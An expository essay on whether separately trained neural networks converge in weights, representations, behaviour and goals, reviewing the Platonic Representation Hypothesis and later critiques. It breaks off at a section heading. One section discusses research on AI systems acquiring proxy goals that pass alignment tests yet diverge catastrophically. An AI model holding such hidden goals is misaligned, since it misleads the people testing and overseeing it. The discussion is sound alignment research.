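# Do independently trained neural networks converge or diverge?

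## Seeds, training pipelines and the ways two networks can be alike

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. The weights start at random values. A training procedure then runs the network on examples, scores the results with a formula (the objective), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, often repeating this millions of times. Language models, image classifiers and game-playing agents are all trained this way, with variations. Because the starting values are random, training the same kind of network twice on the same data produces different weights. The evidence is mixed on whether the resulting networks also work differently. Separately trained networks often organise their inputs in much the same way, but networks with equal test scores can behave differently on inputs unlike those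 in the test.

### Training as a random draw

The training pipeline is everything about a training run except its chance elements. It includes the data, the architecture (how many units the network has and how they connect), the objective, settings such as the size of each weight change, and the order of the stages. The chance elements come from a random-number generator, which turns one starting number, the random seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Two runs with the same pipeline and different seeds differ only in these chance elements.

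What the seed controls varies between experiments. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), it set both the starting weights and the order of the data for networks trained on images, but only the starting weights for networks trained on chess. Many image generators have another source of chance, because their training adds fresh noise at every step. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured the effect of each source separately in *The FID Lottery*. They trained 25 copies of an image generator from different seeds and scored each by FID, a measure of how far the statistics of generated pictures are from those of real ones. The scores had a mean of 34.7 and a standard deviation of 0.44. Varying only the noise reproduced 77% of that spread, varying only the starting weights 67%, and varying only the data order 51% (the effects overlap,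 so the percentages sum to more than 100). They then fixed all three and retrained 24 times. Tiny rounding differences between graphics processors still drove the weights about 5–6% apart, but the spread in scores fell to 0.05.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, write training as a map applied over and over:

θ_T = 𝒯^T(θ₀; ξ)

Here θ₀ is the list of starting weights, ξ is the set of all random events during training, and θ_T is the list of weights after T steps. A seed that fixes θ₀ and ξ also fixes θ_T, apart from rounding differences. If the seed is random, the trained network is a draw from a probability distribution, P(θ | pipeline), that depends only on the pipeline.

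The solution a network reaches is very sensitive to small changes at the start of training. Kwok and colleagues trained pairs of small image classifiers from the same initial weights and with the same randomness, but disturbed one copy. Changing a single weight at the outset was enough to send the copies to separate solutions, meaning that the error rose along the straight line between their final weights. Disturbances of the same size had far less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training.

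Each pipeline has its own distribution of trained systems. The reachable region is the set of all systems that would be produced with non-negligible probability by at least one pipeline people could feasibly run, given the data, computing power and methods open to them. The definition only works if systems are grouped by kind, such as classifiers that rely on texture or agents that hoard keys, since any exact list of a billion weights has a probability close to zero. The region could be wide because the results of a single pipeline vary between runs, or because different pipelines produce different kinds of system. An experiment that changes only the seed samples only the first source of variation.

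### Five levels of comparison

Two draws can match in one respect and differ in another, so the claim that networks converge needs a level attached to it.

1. Weights: whether the two lists of numbers agree.
2. Representations: a representation is the vector of internal activations that a network assigns to an input, and the comparison is usually about whether both networks place the same inputs close together.
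3. Behaviour on familiar inputs: whether the outputs agree on unseen examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The held-out score, meaning performance on such examples, is a coarse summary of this level, because two networks can have equal scores and make their mistakes on different examples.
4. Behaviour off-distribution: whether the outputs agree on inputs that differ systematically from the training data.
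5. Goals: whether two systems that act in the world pursue the same ends across situations.

If two networks have the same architecture and identical weights, they are also alike at every level further down the list. Few other inferences from one level to another are safe, and a network small enough to check by hand shows why.

Suppose a network with two hidden units computes "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. Each hidden unit applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Unit A computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), unit B computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and the output is A − 2B. For the input (1, 1), A is 2 and B is 1, so the output is 0, which is correct.

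Now swap the two units, moving each one's incoming and outgoing weights along with it. Written out unit by unit (two incoming weights, a constant, an outgoing weight), the list

(1, 1, 0, 1; 1, 1, −1, −2)

becomes

(1, 1, −1, −2; 1, 1, 0, 1).

Half of the eight entries have changed. The output is now −2B + A, which equals A − 2B for every input. Reordering the hidden units never changes the output of a network with one hidden layer, because that output is a sum, Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 10! ways, which gives about 3.6 million weight lists for a single function. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) describes the same symmetry in deeper networks, where a layer's weight matrix W becomes P W Qᵀ. Here P reorders that layer's units and Q reorders those of the layer before.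 This permutation symmetry is the main reason that a raw difference in weights is weak evidence that two networks compute different functions.

Not every difference in weights is a reordering, though. Kwok and colleagues looked for a reordering that would bring their diverged twins back together, but the barrier between them did not shrink. They concluded that the twins had probably learned different functions, although their search was approximate and could have missed a better match. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) cites contrary evidence that networks with different starting weights reach the same region of weight space once reordering is taken into account.

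Two networks can also behave the same way but have different representations. In a second network for the same task, unit C computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), unit D computes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output is C + D.

| Input | Units A, B | Output A − 2B | Units C, D | Output C + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
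| (½, ½) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two networks give the same outputs on all four inputs of the task, but their hidden representations differ. The first network represents (1, 0) and (0, 1) identically, while the second distinguishes them and represents (0, 0) and (1, 1) identically. Their outputs also differ on an unfamiliar input, (½, ½). Two networks can also have identical hidden representations and compute different functions. If the first network's output is changed to A − B while units A and B stay the same, it computes ordinary "or".

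In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) trained two-unit networks on this task from random starts. The networks reached six distinct solutions in two families. The families computed different functions, and their similarity patterns (which inputs each network treats as alike) were nearly uncorrelated. Theiss and colleagues also proved that spare units make the mismatch worse. For example, adding a unit with an outgoing weight of zero can change the representation by any amount without changing the output. Training that favours small weights reduces this freedom, because under certain conditions the smallest weights that compute a given function yield a single similarity pattern. How much a similarity score reveals about a network's computation therefore depends partly on which solutions the training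 procedure tends to produce.

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues point out in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) that if two classifiers give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference (as in the "or" example). They also warn that high agreement on one set of inputs may only mean that the inputs were easy.

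### Two features that always agree

Most of the evidence for divergence depends on the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose each training example has two features, x₁ and x₂, which are either both +1 or both −1, and the correct answer is that shared value. In a set of animal photographs, x₁ might stand for the animal's shape and x₂ for the background. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Since the features always agree, its prediction equals (w₁ + w₂)x₁, so any weights that sum to 1 fit the data perfectly, including (1, 0), (½, ½), (0, 1) and (3, −2). Testing on held-out examples from the same source would not distinguish these pairs, because the features agree there too.

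For the input x₁ = +1 and x₂ = −1, the prediction becomes w₁ − w₂, and the four pairs of weights give 1, 0, −1 and 5.

The starting weights determine which pair training reaches. The error, (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², has the same slope in w₁ as in w₂, so each step of ordinary gradient descent moves both weights by the same amount and their difference never changes. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3) and outputs +0.4 on the conflicting example. A run that starts at (−0.2, 0.3) ends at (0.25, 0.75) and outputs −0.5. The off-distribution output is the difference between the starting weights, which is set by the random seed.

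A small change to the pipeline removes the scatter. With weight decay, a slight penalty on large weights, the best solution has w₁ = w₂, close to ½ each, whatever the seed. A few training examples in which the features conflict would also remove the scatter, and would let the engineers choose which feature the network relies on.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this condition underspecification and compared it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. They distinguished it from cases where the training data reward the wrong feature. In those cases one would expect every run to fail in the same way, whereas runs of an underspecified pipeline fail in different ways.

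Real networks also learn different rules from the same data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted every training string equally well. Under one, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the other, the parentheses must also nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings. But on 1,000 strings with equal counts and bad nesting, such as "))((()", they split into clusters, some following the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A few judged these strings by the first symbol alone, which they did not do with familiar strings.

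The 270 runs covered 18 pipelines with 15 seeds each, so the experiment also gives some idea of what each factor contributed. One-layer networks never learned nesting. Two- and three-layer networks could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed. Weight decay made the results more uniform, but it pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and three-layer networks towards counting, so it is hard to argue that one rule is simpler and that training will find it.

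Goals raise the same problem, since two agents with different goals act alike wherever those goals call for the same action. The website *If Anyone Builds It*, which accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about AI risk, gives the example of an AI that learns to paint a barn red. It might end up caring about red barns, approving looks, bright colours or smooth arm movements, and any of these would get the barn painted. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also treats several goals as consistent with the same training rewards. Goals are harder to compare than outputs because an observer has to infer them from behaviour in many situations, and an agent may pursue a goal without achieving it.

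### Possible minds and likely ones

Some arguments about AI risk start from how many kinds of mind there could be. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* supposes that there are at least a billion yes-or-no design choices, and so at least 2^1,000,000,000 possible minds, of which human minds are a tiny fraction. This supports claims about what is possible, such as the orthogonality thesis, which is roughly the view that high intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It is a good reply to the claim that every intelligent system must turn out kind, but it doesn't show how probable any kind of mind is. In the two-feature example, the pair (1000, −999) fits the training data perfectly, but no run that starts from small weights will reach it.

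The same gap appears in formal work. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves, within a model, that an AI can pass a wide class of alignment tests and still hold a proxy goal with catastrophic results. The paper acknowledges that this shows only that such proxies exist. Estimating how likely they are requires knowing the probability distribution over goals that training induces. A general preference for simple goals can't supply that distribution, because how simple a goal looks depends on the language used to describe it. The *AI Goals Forecast* from the forecasting project AI 2027 faces the same difficulty. The vast majority of possible goals fall into its category "other", but for most particular goals in that category, it is hard to explain plausibly how an AI would come to have them.

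Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the likely range is fairly narrow in the cases that matter. Thorstad expects that as systems grow more capable and train on a broader range of situations, they will make fewer and milder errors in how their goals carry over to new settings, and notes that many known examples of such errors come from very simple agents. The argument from broader training has some force, since broader data would include cases where the two features disagree. Thorstad's direct evidence is weaker. It includes conversations in which the language model GPT-4o explained why it would be wrong to infect people with tumours to speed up cancer research, but a model can give the right reasons in conversation without acting on them as an agent.

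A firm estimate of the region's width would not show where the region lies. If nearly all feasible pipelines led to one kind of system, engineers could learn a great deal about the next system by testing the first, but any flaw in that kind would appear in nearly every system. If the region is wide, a well-behaved system is weaker evidence about its successors, and engineers have more to gain from learning which parts of the pipeline influence the kind of system they get.

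## The claim that vision and language models come to share one representation

A vision model trained only on pictures and a language model trained only on text have no training examples in common. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh and colleagues at MIT argued that such models are nonetheless coming to represent things in the same way. They argued that networks with different data, objectives and kinds of input are growing more alike in their representations, and that the trend strengthens with larger models and more varied data and tasks. Their more ambitious claim is that the trend has an endpoint, which is a statistical model of the world that produces the data.

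The hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things outside. In this analogy, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of one event. Phillip Isola, the senior author, told Quanta Magazine in *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that vision and language models align "because they're both shadows of the same world". Comparing these two kinds of model matters because networks trained on the same data could converge just by picking up the same quirks of that data, without any special link to reality. The hypothesis is only about representations, and doesn't address whether systems that share one would also share goals.

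### Stitching two networks together

Much of the earlier evidence comes from model stitching, a technique that Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. Take two trained networks, A and B, and cut each after layer ℓ. Join the front of A to the back of B through a small new layer s, usually a linear map:

stitched network = B₍after ℓ₎ ∘ s ∘ A₍up to ℓ₎

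Researchers then freeze everything except s, train s on the task, and measure the accuracy of the stitched network. If it does about as well as B did alone, the back of B can use what the front of A computes. The layer s is necessary because the two networks order their units differently. When Lenc and Vedaldi joined networks without such a layer, the error was above 99%.

They tested this on AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection. AlexNet alone had an error rate of 43%. They replaced its first layers with those of a second network trained on ImageNet, and then with those of a network trained on Places, a collection of scene photos.

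| Layers replaced | Error, donor trained on ImageNet | Error, donor trained on Places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 1–2 | 46% | 47% |
| 1–3 | 46% | 50% |
| 1–4 | 46% | 54% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 65% |

Huh and colleagues cite this as a case where networks trained on different image collections align and still perform well. That is fair for the first two or three layers, but by the fifth layer the network trained on scenes was a poor substitute for the other network.

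Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used the method to test whether successful networks each have their own incompatible internals (the "snowflakes" picture) or are all alike inside (the "Anna Karenina" picture, named after Tolstoy's line about happy families). They measured the stitching penalty, which is the error of the stitched network minus the error of B alone. For pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any layer. It was at most 5 points when one network had learned from labelled images and the other had learned its representation without labels. Layers from a network trained on more data improved a weaker network. When they stitched in an untrained network as a control, the penalty was high. These results favour the Anna Karenina picture,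 at least for vision.

But the penalty can be low even when two networks encode different information. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to name the colour of plain patches and another to read grey handwritten digits. They joined the front of the first to the back of the second with a stitching layer. They then fed in only colour patches and trained that layer to match each colour with a digit. Accuracy reached 100% at every layer they tried, although the patches contained no digits. They also joined the front of an ImageNet classifier to the back of a network that recognises birdsong. The combined network reached 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network reached 78% on its own task. When they fed ten clusters of random noise into the later layers of an ImageNet classifier, accuracy was 100%.

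This happens because, in a space with hundreds of dimensions, a linear map can usually carry any ten cluster centres to any ten other points. If the front network separates the classes cleanly, the stitching layer can relabel the clusters, whatever information produced them. Bansal and colleagues' control doesn't rule this out, because an untrained network doesn't sort its inputs into clean clusters by class. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts the criticism and attributes the failure to ordinary stitching not accounting for which input changes don't affect each network. Stitching is therefore good evidence that both networks separate the classes, but weak evidence that they use the same features to do so.

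### Counting shared neighbours

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the main evidence for the Platonic hypothesis is of another kind. Huh and colleagues describe a representation f by its kernel, the table of similarities it gives between every pair of items:

K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Kernels can be used to compare networks whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions and whose units mean different things. With a set of captioned pictures, they can also be used to compare a vision model with a language model, by checking whether pictures that the vision model represents similarly have captions that the language model represents similarly.

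*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves a bound on the stitching error in terms of kernel alignment, so stitching will work when the kernels are closely aligned. The noise experiment shows that stitching can also work when they are not.

To score the agreement between two kernels, Huh and colleagues used mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, the average share of an item's k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. If S_f(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i under representation f, and S_g(i) is the same under g, then for n items

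overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_f(i) ∩ S_g(i)| / k

Suppose a vision model and a language model each turn five captioned pictures into arrows of equal length on a flat page, so that the nearest neighbours of an item are those at the smallest angle from it. The vision model puts the wolf at 0°, the dog at 10°, the cat at 25°, the sofa at 60° and the forest at 90°. The language model puts the forest at 0°, the wolf at 20°, the dog at 45°, the cat at 55° and the sofa at 80°. With k = 2:

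| Item | Neighbours in the vision model | Neighbours in the language model | Shared | Share of k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | dog, cat | forest, dog | dog | ½ |
| Dog | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | cat, wolf | 1 |
| Cat | dog, wolf | dog, sofa | dog | ½ |
| Sofa | forest, cat | cat, dog | cat | ½ |
| Forest | sofa, cat | wolf, dog | none | 0 |

The shares add up to 2.5, and dividing by the five items gives an overlap of 0.5, which is exactly what chance would give. Each item has four possible neighbours, so two randomly chosen pairs of them overlap by k/(n − 1) = 2/4 on average. With 1,000 items and k = 10, chance would give only about 0.01, so an overlap score means little without k and n.

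The measure ignores the order of the neighbours and everything outside the nearest k. Huh and colleagues chose it after CKA, which compares the similarities among all items, showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They argue that the precise similarity between an orange and Bill Gates may not matter. They also varied k in a related measure and found that the trend became clearer as k shrank. Their argument is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. They found that models increasingly place the same items close together, but found much less evidence that models arrange the whole collection in the same way.

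### Seventy-eight vision models

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues compared only vision models. They took 78 existing ones: 17 vision transformers of different sizes and training methods, 60 convolutional networks (an older design) trained on many different image collections, some of them synthetic, and one untrained convolutional network with random weights. They tested each model on the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark by training a linear classifier on its representation. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the overlap within each group for 1,000 images from Places-365, with k = 10.

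Models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another than weaker models did.

However, the models differed in architecture, data, objective and size, so the result is only a correlation between competence and agreement. A network trained on synthetic patterns would probably do badly on natural photographs and also group them oddly. The stronger models had probably trained on more similar collections of ordinary photographs, which could explain some of their agreement. The experiment also did not compare repeated runs of one training pipeline, so it does not show whether networks that differ only in their random seed converge.

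### Language models compared with vision models

In the second experiment, most of the vision models had not been trained on the same kind of data as the language models. The experiment used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The language models came from three families, BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA, in several sizes. The vision models were transformers trained in five ways, including classification, filling in hidden parts of images, and CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. Huh and colleagues gave each picture to the vision model and its caption to the language model. They computed the overlap, again with k = 10, for pairs of layers and kept the highest score, since nobody knows in advance which layers should correspond.

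Language models that predicted web text better had neighbourhoods that agreed more with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also agreed more with language models. CLIP models agreed most, as expected from their training on captions, and agreed less after further training on image classification alone. In a larger set of language models, those that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or captions, also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

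The overlap peaked at 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, which means the best-matched models shared, on average, between one and two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. Random neighbour lists would score about 0.01 (10/1,023), so the two models clearly have something in common, although picking the best pair of layers raises the score a little even for unrelated models. But the models also clearly disagree about most of an item's nearest neighbours. The overlap shows a rising trend at a low level, and nothing in the data shows that the trend continues to 1. Other researchers have since measured the overlap again, in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) and other papers.

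The measured overlap also depends on the test items. Alexei Efros of Berkeley, who has advised three of the four authors, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions carry very similar information by design, whereas much of what people see is hard to put into words. Huh and colleagues had a language model summarise very detailed image descriptions at various lengths, and found that overlap with the vision models rose as the captions got longer. They read this as support for their claim, because fuller captions ought to bring the two models closer. The result supports Efros's point just as well, because it means the score depends on how much of a picture somebody has put into words. Isola's answer, also in Quanta, is that scientists look for universals, and that commonalities explain more than differences do. That is a reason to study the overlap that exists, but it doesn't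 show how large the overlap is.

### Three proposed causes

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that could produce convergence.

The first is the number of tasks. Each task rules out some representations, so fewer are good enough for a hundred tasks than for ten. In the two-feature case, conflicting examples similarly narrow the choice of weights. Predicting text is in effect a huge collection of tasks, so general-purpose models should have less room to differ.

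The second argument for convergence concerns capacity. If there is a single best representation for the usual training objectives, small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations instead. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express it. The argument is weak in assuming a single best representation. If several are equally good, larger networks can express all of them and may still learn different ones.

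The third pressure, simplicity bias, is meant to deal with that problem. A larger network has more ways to fit the same data, including needlessly complicated ones. Penalties such as weight decay favour simple fits, and deep networks seem to favour them even without a penalty. Huh and colleagues propose that this bias grows with size. But it can only bring networks together if the same fits are simple for all of them, and in the parentheses experiment the rule that weight decay favoured depended on the number of layers.

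The 2024 paper argues for these causes without testing them separately. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the first in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of networks on the same images, each containing a coloured shape and a digit, and varied which attributes each network learned to name. In the first condition, one network learned the shape and the other the digit. In the second, each learned two attributes, one of them shared. In the third, both learned colour, shape and digit. The similarity between the networks' representations, measured by CKA, rose with each condition. In separate experiments, sharing more training examples also raised similarity, and the link was strongest when tasks and data both overlapped.

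This is useful support, but the networks were small and each pair had the same architecture. The number of attributes also rose with the overlap, so the design can't separate the effect of having more tasks, which the hypothesis is about, from the effect of having the same tasks. The effect of shared data also complicates the Platonic reading, because companies train their models on much the same web pages.

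*Representation biases* (2025) suggests that easy features may dominate the representations of all networks, whether or not those features matter most to what the networks compute. Two models could then have many neighbours in common because both represent the obvious things about a scene, and still differ in the features that drive their decisions. The paper also allows for the more optimistic possibility that real constraints on learning push systems to similar solutions.

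### Why some learners would reach the same kernel

Huh and colleagues offer a derivation for the ambitious part of the hypothesis, set in an idealised world. They show that under certain assumptions a vision model and a language model would end up with the same kernel, and they identify that kernel.

In this model, the world is a sequence of discrete events, z₁, …, z_T, that nobody sees directly. A camera turns each event into an image x, and a writer turns each into a text y. The most important assumption is that both mappings are one-to-one, meaning that each event always gives the same image and the same text, and no two events share an image or a text.

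Let P(a, b) be the probability that a randomly chosen pair of observations close together in time consists of a and b, and let P(a) and P(b) be the overall frequencies of a and b. A contrastive learner learns to distinguish positive pairs, drawn from nearby moments with probability P(a, b), from negative pairs, drawn independently with probability P(a)P(b). It scores each pair by the inner product of the two representations, and a high score means the pair is probably positive.

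The best possible score is the logarithm of the true odds. If a fraction p of all pairs are positive, Bayes' rule gives

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ p · P(a, b) / ((1 − p) · P(a) P(b)) ]

The logarithm splits into two terms:

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + log [ p / (1 − p) ]

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. Suppose red and orange each make up a tenth of all observations. By chance they would form 0.01 of nearby pairs, which would give a PMI of 0. If they instead form 0.03, their PMI is log 3, or about 1.1. The second term is a constant, so a perfectly trained contrastive learner has a kernel equal to PMI plus a constant.

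So far this concerns images alone. The one-to-one assumption now does its work. If every event has exactly one image and exactly one text, then images and texts are merely two sets of names for the events, and changing names leaves probabilities alone. Red and orange patches appear together exactly as often as the words "red" and "orange", and exactly as often as the events behind them. Hence

⟨f_image(x_a), f_image(x_b)⟩ − c_image = PMI(z_a, z_b) = ⟨f_text(y_a), f_text(y_b)⟩ − c_text

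and the two models have the same kernel, apart from a constant.

The equality fails when one word covers two events. The word "apple", an example from the paper's project page, does not specify whether the fruit is red or green. Suppose that red apples, green apples and strawberries each make up a tenth of events, that red apples and strawberries form 0.03 of nearby pairs, and that green apples and strawberries form 0.005. The image model distinguishes the apples and learns a PMI with strawberries of log 3 = 1.1 for red apples and log 0.5 = −0.7 for green ones. The text model's data contain only "apple", which has frequency 0.2 and appears with "strawberry" in 0.035 of pairs, so it learns log(0.035/0.02) = 0.56 for both. More data and bigger networks would not close this gap, because each model has already learned its own data perfectly.

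The argument also requires the PMI table to have a suitable form, because a kernel made of inner products cannot represent every table of numbers. Huh and colleagues prove that the table has this form if the world is smooth enough, but their smoothness condition requires that no two different events occur together more often than chance. Red and orange would violate it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they expect that it can be relaxed. The argument also assumes that both models sample the same events at the same rates, though people photograph things and write about them at different rates. Finally, the proof covers contrastive learners, whereas the language models in the Wikipedia experiment learned by predicting the next word. Huh and colleagues point to similar results for predictive learners but do not extend the proof to them.

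"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" tests the idea on colours. It counts how often pairs of pixel colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, computes the PMI, and arranges the colours in space so that those with high PMI lie close together. The layout roughly matches one built from human colour perception. Layouts of 20 colour words from two language models, one contrastive and one predictive, also roughly match the human one. But colour suits the theory unusually well, because a colour word refers to a fairly narrow range of visual appearances.

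Later theory covers more kinds of learners but has done less to loosen the main assumption. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) sets up a theorem for joint-embedding predictive architectures, which learn to predict the representation of one observation from that of a related one. The theorem still assumes that different states of the world always produce different observations in every medium. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports no consensus on what the representations converge to, so PMI is not an agreed endpoint.

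### Limits that the authors name

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that images and text don't always correspond one-to-one. Words may fail to convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to see what picture would express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a weaker hypothesis, in which two models align only up to a ceiling set by the information their inputs share and by each model's capacity. This version is much easier to believe but harder to refute, since a low alignment score could always mean a low ceiling. Without an independent estimate of the ceiling, a score like 0.16 can't count for or against it.

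They also restrict the claim to systems that perform well on many tasks. A program that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have almost nothing in common, and for a narrow purpose a shortcut detached from reality may work better than a faithful model. The trend isn't universal even among broader systems. They note that robotics has no standard way to represent the state of the world, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the data.

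"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also raises the concern that researchers' habits make networks alike. Researchers often set out to build systems that reason and perform like humans, and they favour designs that run well on the available chips. Both habits would make networks similar even if other kinds of intelligence were possible. The 78 vision models and the language models all came from this one research culture, so the experiments can't separate the effect of these habits from the effect of modelling the same reality. If the habits account for much of the agreement, the range of representations that networks could reach could be a good deal wider than existing models suggest, because it includes those from pipelines that people could run but haven't.

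## New measurements of the shared-representation claim

Huh and colleagues based their case mostly on the finding that the better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbourhoods agreed with those of a vision model. Several groups measured this trend again in 2026, and they disagree about how much of it is real. One reason for doubt is that some similarity scores rise as models grow, even if the models have nothing in common.

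### How unrelated models can look similar

CKA is the score most exposed to this problem. Let X and Y be two networks' activations on the same n items, with one row per item and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's mean. The common linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The table XᵀY has one entry for every pairing of a unit in the first network with a unit in the second, and the entry is large if the two units rise and fall together across the items. The denominator rescales the result so that identical representations score 1.

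In any finite set of items, two unrelated units still vary together slightly by chance. Squaring these chance covariances removes their signs, so they add up instead of cancelling. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić proved that for independent networks with standardised, uncorrelated units, the squared covariances sum to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average, where n is the number of items and d₁ and d₂ are the networks' widths (numbers of units). After the rescaling, two sets of random vectors of width d score about d/(n + d). With the 1,024 items of the original experiment, that is 0.5 for networks 1,024 units wide and 0.8 for networks 4,096 units wide. Units in real networks are correlated, which lowers this baseline, but it still tends to rise with width. The chance level of neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

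Depth adds a second bias, because the reported score is the best match among all pairs of layers. A 12-layer and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs that could score high by chance, while a 24-layer and an 80-layer model have 1,920. When Gröger and colleagues simulated models using random numbers, the best CKA score was clearly higher for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Larger language models are usually both wider and deeper, so both biases can raise the score with scale even if the models aren't converging.

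### Shuffling the captions

Gröger and colleagues proposed correcting for the score each pair of models would get by chance. To find that score, they shuffle the captions so that each picture is matched with another picture's caption, which removes any real correspondence without changing either model's vectors.

1. Score every pair of layers with the captions in the right order, and keep the highest score, T.
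2. Shuffle the captions, using the same shuffle for every layer of the language model, and again keep the highest score.
3. Repeat the second step K times.
4. Sort these K scores together with T and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ. For K = 200, this is the 191st of the 201 scores.
5. Report (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if T is below τ.

Every shuffle repeats the search over layers, so the threshold includes any inflation the search causes. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large pair scores 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50. Both pairs have a corrected score of 0.20, so the correction removes the apparent rise.

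Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, using the original Wikipedia pictures. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only similarities between close items showed no alignment after correction. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but not at the same distances. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge only on local neighbourhood relationships. Some correlation with CKA remains, though, and the 204 pairs contain only 12 different language models from three families, so none of these correlations is very precise.

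*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* suggests why networks could agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. In its statistical model, every item has a few attributes (a wolf is furry, wild and four-legged), and each network represents every attribute with a direction and a weight. Items that share many attributes end up close together in any good network, but the exact distances depend on weights that differ between networks. The paper also argues that the extra agreement among wide networks is not spurious, because a wider space has more room to keep the attributes apart. This is a fair objection to arguments based on random vectors, but it is weaker against the shuffling test, which uses the models' own vectors.

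The word "local" may also be wrong. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Overlap is local and depends only on which items are close, while CKA is global and also depends on how close they are. To separate these two differences, the researchers built a global measure that doesn't compare distances. For each model, they linked all the items into one tree with the smallest total length, then counted the links that the two trees shared. This score also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

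They then gave each shared link less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length. At a setting where a 10% disagreement reduced a link's weight by about 60%, the neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. Stricter settings also flattened the trend with capability, which is good evidence that distances are what fails to converge. The tree is less convincing as a global measure because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These links make up at least half of the tree, so the two scores partly count the same links.

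### Fifteen million pictures

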